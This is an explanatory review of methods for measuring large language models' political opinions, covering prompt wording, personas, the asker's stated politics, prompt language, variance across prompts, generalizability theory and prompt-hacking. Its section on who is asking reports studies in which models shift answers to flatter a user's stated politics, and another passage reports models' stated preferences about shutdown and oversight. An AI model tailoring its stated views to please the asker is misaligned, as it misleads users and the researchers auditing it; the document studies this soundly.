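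With a small number of labeled examples, all the models learned about as fast from irrelevant prompts as from proper ones. Even without examples, the smaller version of T0, an early instruction-tuned model, did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. But T0++, which was instruction-tuned on more datasets, did significantly better with proper instructions when it had no examples, though it still did surprisingly well with bad ones. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", mattered much more than the instruction. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) reports that training on simplified instructions worked almost as well as training on full ones, and suggests that the models had mainly learned which outputs were allowed.

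Newer models' answers depend more on what a question means. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* also reversed its questions, asking, for example, whether Russia was "unjustified" instead of "justified". GPT-4o and DeepSeek kept the same stance on all 24 issues, and GPT-5 changed on 2. Mistral 7B, the weakest of the nine models, changed on 8. Some changes may have been reasonable, because not all the pairs were true opposites. One question asked whether Palestinians are entitled to their land and its counterpart asked whether Israelis are, and a person could say yes to both.

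This differs from Webson and Pavlick's experiment, which changed the instruction and kept the sentences the same. Surface cues still have an effect, since some recent models in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* answered "No" to most questions in either direction.

### Who seems to be speaking

A prompt is also evidence about whose text the model is continuing. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, develops this idea by describing a chatbot as playing a character that fits the conversation so far. Usually many characters fit, and sampling narrows them down as the text grows. In the paper's example, a game of twenty questions, a model that says it has thought of an object has not fixed on one, so regenerating its final answer can produce a different object that also fits its earlier replies.

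Applied to opinions, the idea gives a simple sum over possible speakers s:

P(agree | prompt) = sum of P(s | prompt) × P(agree | s, prompt)

Suppose a prompt about the car ban is equally likely to come from a cycling campaigner, who would agree 95% of the time, or a motorist, who would agree 15% of the time. The model then agrees 55% of the time. If a phrase such as "car-free streets" raises the probability that the speaker is the campaigner to 70%, the model agrees 71% of the time, although neither speaker's opinion has changed. This explanation fits base models best, because instruction tuning gives a model a default character, the assistant.

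Asking a model to answer as a particular person can change the opinions it expresses. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open instruction-tuned models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented personas, such as a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. When the personas had no political label, most stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant. Depending on the model, their scores covered between 14% and 49% of the chart, with larger models covering more.

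Adding "right-authoritarian" to the personas moved every model in the intended direction. Llama 3.1 70B moved an average of 4.7 points on the economic axis and 7.2 on the social axis, while rewording its prompt moved its average position by only 0.7 points. The difference was smaller for Mistral 7B, which moved 1.4 and 2.7 points with the label and 1.6 with rewording. Adding "left-libertarian" worked less reliably, and three of the four small models moved to the right on economics, perhaps because "libertarian" often refers to support for free markets.

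Demographic details have much less effect on accuracy. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) used data from American respondents to the World Values Survey and asked two small models 31 of its questions. Each model answered with and without a description of a respondent's age, gender, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

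| Model | Exact matches without a persona | Exact matches with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| Random guessing | 27.3% | – |

Most questions showed little difference, but a few showed a large one, especially for Qwen. The study measured agreement with real people, not the size of the shift, so some answers may have moved a long way without becoming more accurate. Still, the result fits the sum over speakers, because a political label is a good predictor of someone's answers to a political test, whereas age and income predict little about most of the answers in this survey.

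A model's ability to play a character when told to doesn't show that an ordinary change of wording works the same way. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a closer comparison, using Cohen's kappa to measure how well models' survey answers under one prompt match their answers under others. For GPT-5.4, kappa averaged 0.80 over three rewordings, but fell to 0.57 when the prompt no longer involved pretending and to 0.55 when the model answered as a language model. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 0.72, 0.71 and 0.78, so changing the speaker had no more effect than rewording. Refusals count as a separate answer and may account for part of GPT-5.4's fall.

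Models can also pick up a speaker's politics from examples. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) used 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. They first used the system prompt to assign a left-wing or right-wing role, and then to list positions on nine topics. Neither had much effect on most models, including GPT-4.1, though Gemma 2 2B and the "mini" and "nano" versions of GPT-5 were the main exceptions. They then put four sample questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's prompt. This shifted most models' answers to economic questions, and adding more examples shifted them further.

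For most models, these apparent changes of ideology failed a further check. When the researchers reversed the test questions so that "Yes" opposed freedom, most models shifted in the wrong political direction, though Gemma and the two GPT-5 models still shifted correctly. The examples may have changed how readily the other models said "Yes", whatever the question. The researchers had tried to prevent this by randomly mixing "Yes" and "No" answers among the examples, so the cause remains unclear.

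How a prompt conveys the speaker also seems to matter. Llama 3.3 70B hardly responded to nine political examples in English when Bianchi and colleagues combined the original and reversed questions. But in Bernardelle and colleagues' study, the term "right-authoritarian" moved the same model by 5.2 points on economic questions and 6.9 on social ones.

### Who seems to be asking

People adjust what they say to their audience, and survey researchers have long known that answers depend on who conducts the interview. Models may do something similar through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 on six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

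Researchers took the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most and added a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," leaving the questions and answer options unchanged. They then compared each of the model's answers with the real answers of people who leaned towards each party.

| Stated asker | Questions on which a model was closer to Democrats (range over six models) |
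|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the same model's figure with no stated asker |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models moved from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones when the asker was a conservative Republican. On the Political Compass Test, every model except GPT-4o crossed the midpoint. Repeated runs, including some at a temperature of 0, gave the same pattern, so sampling noise doesn't explain it.

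Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the conservative asker moved answers 8 times as far as the progressive one did, but part of this asymmetry comes from the scale. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 73% of questions can move only 27 points further in that direction. On a log-odds scale, which has no ceiling, the conservative asker's effect is roughly twice the progressive asker's, based on the midpoints of the ranges in the table.

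The sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is also ambiguous. It describes the asker, but a model could read it as a request for a conservative Republican's view, which would make it a persona prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the effect, but argue that it doesn't explain all of it, mainly because of a follow-up on 30 questions. In the follow-up, the models had to name the answer the asker wanted to hear before giving their own. They named the Democratic answer 75% of the time with no stated asker, 87% with the progressive asker and 19% with the conservative one. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time.

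Törnberg and Schimmel argue from this that the usual left-wing result is partly an adjustment to an imagined academic. Another of their tests weakens that argument. If the imagined academic caused much of the lean, replacing the academic with someone else should reduce it. But when the asker was a retiree filling in a postal survey or an "ordinary American", answers moved right by only 0.03 to 0.04 on their distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. A student doing homework made practically no difference. A model may also name the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants because it treats that answer as correct. The experiment is strong evidence that models adjust to an asker's stated politics, but much weaker evidence about where their default lean comes from.

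A user probably also has more influence when the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a user's stated opinion raised models' confidence more on hard factual questions than on easy ones. If opinions work the same way, a user's politics should matter most on issues where the model has no strong tendency of its own.

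### The language of the prompt

Changing the language of a question can change which side a model supports. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* includes seven issues between sides that speak different languages, such as the dispute between Greece and Turkey over islands in the Aegean. Seven models answered each question in both languages, and their stance reversed between the two in 18 of 49 cases (36.7%). GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. Translation changed these models' stance 30 times, only slightly more than the 27 times an opposing argument in English did, even though many issues had two translations and a change in either one counted.

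The paper's explanation, that models draw more on texts in the language of the prompt, is plausible but untested. The models may also have adjusted their answers to the user, since someone who writes in Turkish is probably Turkish. A test could separate the two explanations by having a self-described Greek user ask in Turkish and a self-described Turkish user ask in Greek. Translation errors could also account for some of the changes, because the researchers machine-translated both the questions and the answers.

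Some stances were the same in every language. No model's stance that Palestinians are oppressed changed when the researchers switched the language, reversed the question or added an opposing argument.

### Random scatter and systematic shifts

Suppose a researcher asks about the car ban in 100 different ways. Each wording shifts d at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and something common to all the wordings lowers d by 0.5. Averaging over the wordings reduces the random part to about 0.05 but leaves the shared part at 0.5. The instability described by Liu and Chu, and by Qin and colleagues, should mostly produce random scatter, because it has no preferred political direction. An apparent speaker or asker, or the language of the prompt, should produce a shared shift. The model answers a hundred English paraphrases with no stated asker as if the same kind of person had asked them all,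 so averaging the answers cannot remove that effect. Either kind of shift can change the answer when the options are nearly tied.

Averaging probabilities across wordings doesn't completely remove the effect of scatter either, because the agreement rate is not a linear function of d. If d is 3.5 under one wording and 0.5 under another, the agreement rates are 97% and 62%, which average to 80%, but the average d of 2 corresponds to 88%. Scatter therefore pulls averaged agreement rates towards 50% and makes a model look more moderate than it is under a typical wording.

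Ok and colleagues show, by varying the order of answer options, that the two problems need different remedies. Their measure of how unevenly a model's answers are spread across the option letters equals the share of questions whose answers flip when the order changes, multiplied by how strongly the answers to those questions favor particular letters. Correcting for the model's general preference for each letter mainly reduced the second factor and prevented almost no flips. Combining the probabilities from each order with those from its reverse stopped the flips on about a third of the affected questions, but some of the resulting stable answers were wrong.

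A researcher can cancel a model's preference for the word "No" by asking the reverse of each question as well, much as Faulborn and colleagues did. The asker's politics are harder to balance. In Törnberg and Schimmel's data, averaging the results for progressive and conservative askers would put the models closer to Democrats on about 59% of questions, compared with 70–77% when the prompt didn't describe the asker. Both figures depend on a choice about who is asking, so neither is the models' true position.

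## Using generated text as a measuring instrument

A prompt is part of the measuring instrument, just as the wording of a question is part of a poll. A researcher who reports how often a model agrees with the car ban has to decide which prompts the claim covers and estimate how far off the result could be when only some of those prompts were tried.

### Choosing the set of prompts

Let S be a set of prompts and w(x) the weight of each prompt x, with weights that add up to one. The quantity to estimate is the average agreement rate over the set:

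T = the sum of w(x) × A(x) over all prompts x in S.

The right set of prompts, S, depends on the purpose. To measure how a model answers its users, S should contain users' own messages, weighted by frequency, along with the product's system prompt. To measure the beliefs of the people who wrote a text, S should contain sentence openings in their style. To predict a poll, S should keep the pollster's question exactly as respondents saw it and vary only what they did not see, such as the instruction to the model and the layout of the persona.

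In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) recommend averaging results across versions of a prompt feature if the reported result doesn't name that feature and the versions are interchangeable, as with equivalent wordings. If the result names the feature, or if there is any doubt, they recommend reporting each version separately.

Li and Ni's main example compares two small models on school science questions, using 16 combinations of wording and option order. Llama 3.2 3B was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2 1.5B when the prompt contained no worked examples, but 16.6 points less accurate when it contained two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen2 ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. They found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

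By this rule, a study of the car ban could average over paraphrases and option orders, but should report results separately by prompt language, answer format and the asker's stated politics, since answers to a progressive asker can't stand in for answers to a conservative one. Separating settings is safer than merging them, because it loses only some statistical power if they turn out to agree, while merging them can give a misleading answer if they disagree.

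### The error from using a few prompts

Suppose a researcher draws k prompts at random from S, in proportion to their weights, and samples n answers to each. The agreement rate measured for prompt i is

T + b_i + e_i

where b_i is the gap between that prompt's true rate and T, and e_i is sampling noise. Let σ_b² be the variance of b across prompts, and σ_w² the average variance of a single answer around its own prompt's rate. Averaging n answers to one prompt divides σ_w² by n but doesn't reduce b_i, because all n answers share it. Averaging over k independently drawn prompts then divides both parts by k:

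variance of the estimate = σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(kn)

For example, suppose the average agreement rate is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between prompts. A yes-or-no answer then has a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Differences between prompts account for 0.15² = 0.0225 of this, which leaves 0.2275 within prompts. The table compares three ways to allocate 1,000 answers.

| Design | Variance from prompts | Variance from sampling | Standard error |
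|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1,000 answers | 0.0225 | 0.0002 | 0.151 |
| 20 prompts, 50 answers each | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.016 |

Even with a million answers to the single prompt, the standard error would still be 0.150. The usual formula for 1,000 independent answers gives 0.016, which is correct only for the last design and nearly ten times too small for the first.

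A researcher doesn't need to know σ_b or σ_w in advance, because the standard deviation of the k measured rates, divided by √k, includes both sources of error. This estimate is unreliable when k is very small. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which applies the same two-stage formula to benchmarks, notes that standard errors computed from a few groups tend to be too small, and that benchmarks often draw on only 2 to 10 sources. If the researcher runs every prompt in S, the first term of the formula disappears, but the result then applies only to that list of prompts.

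Some studies of simulated respondents already make this kind of correction. Weeber and colleagues drew 200 answers to each description of an imaginary person, so they grouped the answers by description when calculating standard errors. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), 500 simulated respondents came from 57 to 120 distinct prompts, because many respondents had the same demographic details. Treating the prompts rather than the respondents as the independent units made the median confidence interval 2.27 times wider. None of the paper's conclusions changed, though one based on a weaker effect might have.

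### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The formula covers only the scatter between prompts, not a shift they all share. Suppose every prompt in a study lists "Yes" first, and this raises agreement by 10 points. With 20 prompts and 50 answers to each, the typical total error is about 10.7 points. With 1,000 prompts it is still 10.0 points, but the error is harder to notice because the 95% confidence interval extends only one point either side of the biased estimate.

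An unrepresentative set of prompts has a similar effect even when each prompt is sound. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 paraphrases of "Should cities ban private cars?" and finds an agreement rate of 60%, with a tiny standard error, but most users ask for help with a letter to the council, and the model supports the ban in 45% of those letters. The 60% precisely measures agreement on survey-style prompts, but the researcher can infer little from it about what users receive. Templates taken from real chats, like those in IssueBench, reduce this problem, while generating more paraphrases of the same survey question does not.

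Reliability can be high when validity is low. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability, which is consistency when the same prompt is run again, from parallel-forms reliability, which is consistency across equivalent wordings. A model that always picks the first option would score perfectly on both if the options stayed in the same order. Checking validity requires outside evidence, such as a sample of real conversations for a claim about users or a human survey for a claim about the public.

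### A test for simulated A/B surveys

Companies use A/B tests to find out which of two messages people prefer, and some now run them on simulated customers. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, May 2026) showed that the usual statistical tests can give badly wrong results when the customers are simulated.

Their example compares sneakers with boots. They wrote 100 shopper personas, such as a 59-year-old single professor with a high income, and paraphrased the statements "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" and "I'd like to buy a pair of boots". Each prompt gave a model one persona and one paraphrase, presented as another customer's statement, and asked it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the persona would be interested in buying the product. Ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen3 families answered 1.5 million such prompts in total.

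A standard method, the sign test, counts how many personas said "Yes" more often to one message than to the other. If 35 of 50 personas prefer sneakers, the test gives a p-value of about 0.007, because 50 fair coin tosses would rarely split so unevenly. But the test assumes that the personas are independent, and they all read the same paraphrases. If one way of describing sneakers happens to make the model say "Yes" more often, it can shift most of the personas toward sneakers together. In nine of Helm and Priebe's ten models, between 9% and 48% of the variation caused by paraphrasing was common to all personas. They could not estimate this share for the tenth model because it always said "Yes".

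Their alternative treats each paraphrase, rather than each persona, as a piece of evidence:

1. Pair each paraphrase of message A with one of message B, and calculate the difference in "Yes" rates, averaged over all personas and repeats.
2. Average these differences over all the pairs.
3. Flip the sign of each pair's difference at random, recalculate the average, and repeat many times. If the messages are equally appealing, each difference was as likely to be positive as negative, so the flipped averages show what chance alone can produce.
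4. The p-value is the share of flipped averages at least as far from zero as the real one.

To measure false positives, the researchers split 50 paraphrases about sneakers into two halves and treated them as competing messages. Any preference between the halves was a false alarm, and a valid test at the 5% level should produce one about 5% of the time. The table gives the rates for four of the models, with ten paraphrases per message and five repeats.

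| Model | Sign test, 10 personas | New test, 10 personas | Sign test, 50 personas | New test, 50 personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 20% | 8% | 56% | 8% |
| Ministral 14B | 24% | 6% | 59% | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 2% | 71% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 32% | 5% | 71% | 5% |

Adding personas made the sign test worse because it counted each one as independent evidence. In all the designs with 50 personas, its false-positive rate was 31% to 72% for the nine usable models, compared with 2% to 8% for the new test. Each rate comes from 200 random subsamples, so a measured rate of 8% could reflect a true rate of 5%.

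The theory in the paper has two weak points. First, the printed model gives the paraphrases of both messages the same effects, which would cancel out in the comparison and leave the sign test valid. The false positives occur only if each message's paraphrases have their own effects, as they did in the experiment. Second, five pairs of paraphrases allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest exact p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. A test of this form needs at least six pairs to properly reach the 5% level, yet the paper reports that the test detected a difference up to 67% of the time with five. The software may therefore differ from the printed algorithm. Neither problem changes the main finding about the sign test, which rests on measured false positives.

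The advice on dividing a fixed number of responses between paraphrases and repeats follows from the error formula. With 50 personas, 5 paraphrases and 20 repeats, Ministral 14B detected a preference between sneakers and boots in 49% of samples. With 20 paraphrases and 5 repeats, which require the same number of responses, it detected one in 100%. With 5 paraphrases, increasing the repeats from 5 to 20 made no difference.

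The test still can't correct for anything that all the prompts share, including the persona format and the final question. It also doesn't show what real customers prefer. Ministral 8B favored sneakers and Qwen3 8B favored boots, so Helm and Priebe recommend repeating such surveys on several models and limiting each conclusion to the model it came from.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, extends the same reasoning beyond prompts and repeats to any number of sources of variation. It divides the total variance among the features of a study, such as the model, the question and the prompt, and among their interactions. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when a wording raises agreement on one question and lowers it on another. Researchers can then calculate how reliable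 a different design would be before they run it.

In the simplest case, the reliability of an average over K prompts follows from the reliability ρ of a single prompt:

reliability of the average = Kρ ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Li and Ni found that a single combination of wording and option order measured the difficulty of benchmark questions with a reliability of at most 0.65. If the reliability of one prompt is 0.65, averaging over four prompts raises it to 0.88.

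Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the theory to models' stated preferences about their own treatment. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, human oversight and losing their memory between conversations, using five instruments, or ways of asking. One was a forced choice between two outcomes. In two others, the model could collect points but had to accept more and more of an unpleasant outcome. In the fourth, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes, and in the fifth, it predicted its own choice. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable scores, so the main analysis covers the other five.

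Hung's coefficient measures how well the differences between models' preferences would hold up with new instruments:

G = V_stable ÷ (V_stable + V_instrument/n_i + V_noise/(n_i × n_r))

Here n_i is the number of instruments and n_r is the number of repeats. V_stable, the variance in models' preferences that doesn't depend on the instrument, was 0.028. V_instrument, the part that changes with the instrument, was 0.196, and V_noise was 0.328.

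| Instruments | Repeats | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.516 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.810 |

Doubling the number of instruments raised G far more than doubling the number of repeats, which had little effect. With one instrument, even unlimited repeats would leave G at about 0.12. Reaching a G of 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% depended on the instrument. The same method gave an average of 28% in simulated data with no instrument effect, so the result isn't just a product of the method.

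Hung is too pessimistic in concluding that a study with one instrument reproduces only about a twentieth of the variance in a model's preferences. The coefficient G counts only differences between models, and the five models largely agreed. Hung's figures also include a variance of 0.188 for preferences that all the models shared. Counting that variance as part of each model's preferences, and the instruments' shared effects as error, raises G to about 0.21 for one instrument and 0.65 for five instruments with five repeats. G also varied greatly by outcome. It was 0.894 for human oversight but zero for four outcomes, including memory and the deletion of a model's weights.

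It's also doubtful whether the five instruments measure the same thing. The forced choice and the predicted choice ranked the outcomes almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), and the two points games agreed fairly well with each other (0.86). But the correlations between the forced choice and the points games were 0.01 and −0.29. By Li and Ni's rule, instruments this different probably need separate results. The figure of 38 refers to instruments, not paraphrases, which would differ from one another much less.

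In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 models to rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. They checked the validity of the ratings against an outside standard, how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The choice of prompt alone explained about 2% of the variation in error, but with an uncertainty range of 0 to 58%. Interactions explained more. For example, the combination of model, prompt and transcript accounted for 14%, so a prompt that helped one model on one lesson could hurt with another model or lesson.

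The models agreed with one another more than with expert human raters. Counting only the ratings that several models agreed on often worsened the match with pupils' learning. Averaging over models, like averaging over prompts, therefore can't remove a shared error.

Researchers also have to decide which variation is signal and which is error. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that models recommend, treats differences between prompts as signal and puts the variance between prompts in the numerator of its coefficient. A study of a model's general opinion of a brand would treat the same differences as error.

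### Multi-prompt evaluation

Benchmark researchers began calling for many prompts per task before most opinion researchers did. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used a language model to paraphrase task instructions, typically producing well over 100 valid versions per task, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. Small edits could have opposite effects on closely related models. When "excludes" was changed to "lacks", accuracy fell by an average of 28 points for one version of Flan-T5 and rose by 46 for a larger version. For 15 of the 25 tasks with automatically generated paraphrases, at least two valid paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings of the models.

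These are old models, and some of the instability may come from the scoring. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the expected answer on many tasks, and Hua and colleagues later found that this kind of scoring can exaggerate prompt sensitivity. But the paper's argument about summary statistics doesn't depend on those results. It recommends the maximum score for a developer who will choose one good prompt for an application, and the average for judging a model's general robustness. A third measure combines the two:

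combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

*Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, reports a model's minimum, maximum, average and combined scores across prompts. On a rhyming task, one model had a maximum of 0.74 but an average of 0.17, so its combined score was only 0.32.

Opinion studies need the average and the spread of results across prompts. A maximum or combined score would treat agreement as success, which makes no sense for a survey.

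Mizrahi and colleagues also checked their paraphrases by hand and found that 84% to 90% were correct. Removing the incorrect ones barely changed the model rankings. This result may not carry over to opinions, because a paraphrase that changes "ban" to "discourage" could raise agreement with the car policy in every model.

Testing hundreds of prompts on every question is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which runs each prompt on a small selection of questions and estimates the rest. Its simplest version borrows a formula from educational testing:

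P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ_i − β_j)))

Here θ_i measures how well prompt i works and β_j how hard question j is. A prompt that does well on hard questions gets a higher θ than one that does equally well on easy ones. With 100 prompts on the MMLU exam questions, the method accurately estimated how scores varied across prompts, using about as much computation as running two prompts in full.

A survey could use the same formula with "agree" in place of "correct", but the simple version assumes that a prompt shifts every answer in the same direction and by the same amount in log odds. This is doubtful for opinions, because a wording can raise agreement with one statement and lower it with another. The average over many questions might still be accurate even if the estimates for individual questions were not. PromptEval also takes the set of prompts as given, and its developers acknowledge that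 how to choose the set is an open question.

Studies of free text often use a model to label the answers, and the paper also shows a risk in doing so. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini 100 differently worded instructions for judging the quality of four models' answers. The answers stayed the same, but the ranking of the four models changed under 36% of the instructions. The prompt given to the judging model is therefore part of the measuring instrument too, and a study that varies only the questions will miss its effect.

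### Measuring without asking a question

Researchers can avoid some of these choices by measuring how predictable a model finds existing texts. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, did this with political writing and speeches. They used perplexity, which for a text t of L tokens is

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P(t))

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Because models divide text into tokens differently, Lerner and Yvon also calculated the information per character. They tested five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, along with their instruction-tuned versions, on party programs and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages.

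Longer texts are easier to predict per character, because the model has more context. A party that writes longer passages would therefore look more favored. To prevent this, the researchers sampled the programs and national debates so that the parties they compared had similar ranges of text length.

They then ranked five families of parties in ten languages, giving 4 points to the most predictable family and 0 to the least. A model that treated them equally would give each an average of 2. Social democratic parties averaged 3.0 to 3.3 across the ten models, and nationalist and radical right parties 0.4 to 0.8. Conservatives also scored above 2 and liberals usually slightly below, so predictability didn't fall steadily from left to right. In the European Parliament, the mainstream left and mainstream right groups were the most predictable or close to it. For the base version of Llama 3.1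 70B, their perplexities were 17.7 and 17.8, compared with 21.0 for the Greens and 21.7 for members without a group. Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a smaller right-wing group, was almost as predictable as the two large ones, at 17.9.

Lerner and Yvon treat equal perplexity as a standard of fairness and show that it has some practical relevance. The less predictable a European Parliament group's text was, the worse the tuned models tended to translate it. With the source text included, the correlations between perplexity and translation quality ranged from −0.52 to −0.95, though each rests on only eight groups.

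Perplexity is less convincing as a measure of opinion. Researchers who use it this way have to assume that the texts differ mainly in their politics, but the texts also differ in topic, vocabulary, style and how often similar text appeared in training. A large party's speeches may be easy to predict because they are full of standard phrases. A model can also assign a high probability to a slogan and still argue against it.

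The paper's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models adds to this doubt. Within most model families, the two versions' perplexities for the European Parliament groups had a correlation of about 0.99. Lerner and Yvon infer that instruction tuning hardly affects political fairness, which they attribute to the original training. But Faulborn and colleagues found that most instruction-tuned models expressed more left-wing opinions than base models did. If tuning changes the opinions that models express but barely changes which parties' texts they predict best, the two methods are probably measuring different things.

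A better controlled comparison would use pairs of sentences that differ only in stance, such as "Cities should ban private cars" and "Cities should not ban private cars". This would keep the topic and most of the style the same, though "not" also changes a sentence's length and how common it is. For models trained on a population's text, subtracting a generic model's log probabilities could remove part of the effect of length and frequency. A sentence's probability would still depend on the text before it, and giving the model no introduction is also a choice of prompt.

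### Choosing a prompt after seeing the answers

Because results vary between prompts, researchers can pick a prompt that gives the answer they want. In the earlier example, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts and reports only the one with the most agreement. If the rates follow a bell curve, the reported rate will average about 0.78. A researcher with the opposite aim could report about 0.22. Anyone who reran either prompt would get the same result, so replication would not reveal the selection.

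*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares this to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Prompt-hacking need not be deliberate. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, and found that most models' published scores were higher than their median scores across a range of plausible prompts. Developers may simply have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

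Results can vary widely with the experimenter's choices. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to make estimates too close to a number seen beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question and other choices, the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have selected three models that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

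Vaccaro proposes preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. In the proposed template, they list the exact model version, the sampling settings and every prompt word for word, including the prompts for any model that scores the answers. They also state how they will treat refusals, and how many prompts and models they tried during development. Those counts matter because researchers who drafted 15 prompts may have chosen one for its result.

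Preregistration is a weaker safeguard here than in a study of people. Data from people usually don't exist yet when the study is registered, but anyone can query a released model, look at the answers and then register the prompt that gave the result they wanted. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) therefore proposes registering the whole procedure and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

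The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to identify AI-generated peer reviews among reviews from 2020, which the researchers assumed people had written. In the other, models judged which of two daily food diaries had fewer calories, and the second day did not actually tend to be lower. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models and counted a configuration as a successful hack if it produced an error of at least 3 percentage points in the desired direction. Successful hacks failed on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In a preregistered trial, 6 of 7 hacks failed on the next model, Grok 4.20.

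The diary result doesn't show that prompts that manipulate one model usually fail on another. With 100 pairs of diaries, a model that guessed at random would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. If every apparent hack were luck, about 69% would therefore fail on the next model, which is close to the reported 72.7%. The protocol is still useful, because a false finding from luck is as misleading as one from a biased prompt.

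Waiting for the next model works well for claims about models in general, or for studies that use a model as a tool to classify data. It works less well for an opinion study of one model, because the next model may really have different opinions. For such a study, a researcher could write 40 prompts, use 20 to develop the method, and leave the other 20 unused until the analysis plan is public. This prevents selection among the final prompts, provided the researcher has not secretly run them.

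### What to report

Publishing the exact prompts is the minimum, but some of the Political Compass papers that Röttger and colleagues reviewed didn't do this. Readers also need to know where the prompts came from, how the researchers weighted them, and how many they discarded. For models accessed through a company's interface, Vaccaro recommends giving the access date as well as the version, because providers can change a model without changing its name.

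Anyone reporting an average should also report the standard deviation across prompts and a standard error that treats prompts, not answers, as the independent units. In the example with 20 prompts, the standard error of 0.037 describes the uncertainty about the average, while the standard deviation of 0.15 describes how much a user's choice of wording could matter. Testing more prompts reduces the standard error but not the standard deviation.

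The claim should be no broader than the set of prompts. For the car ban, a researcher could write: "Across 20 survey-style questions in English, with no stated asker, this version of the model agreed 50% of the time, with a standard error of 4 percentage points and a standard deviation of 15 points between wordings." This is less striking than "The model is divided on banning cars", but another researcher could check it, and a reader would know it doesn't cover essays, other languages or users who mention their politics.
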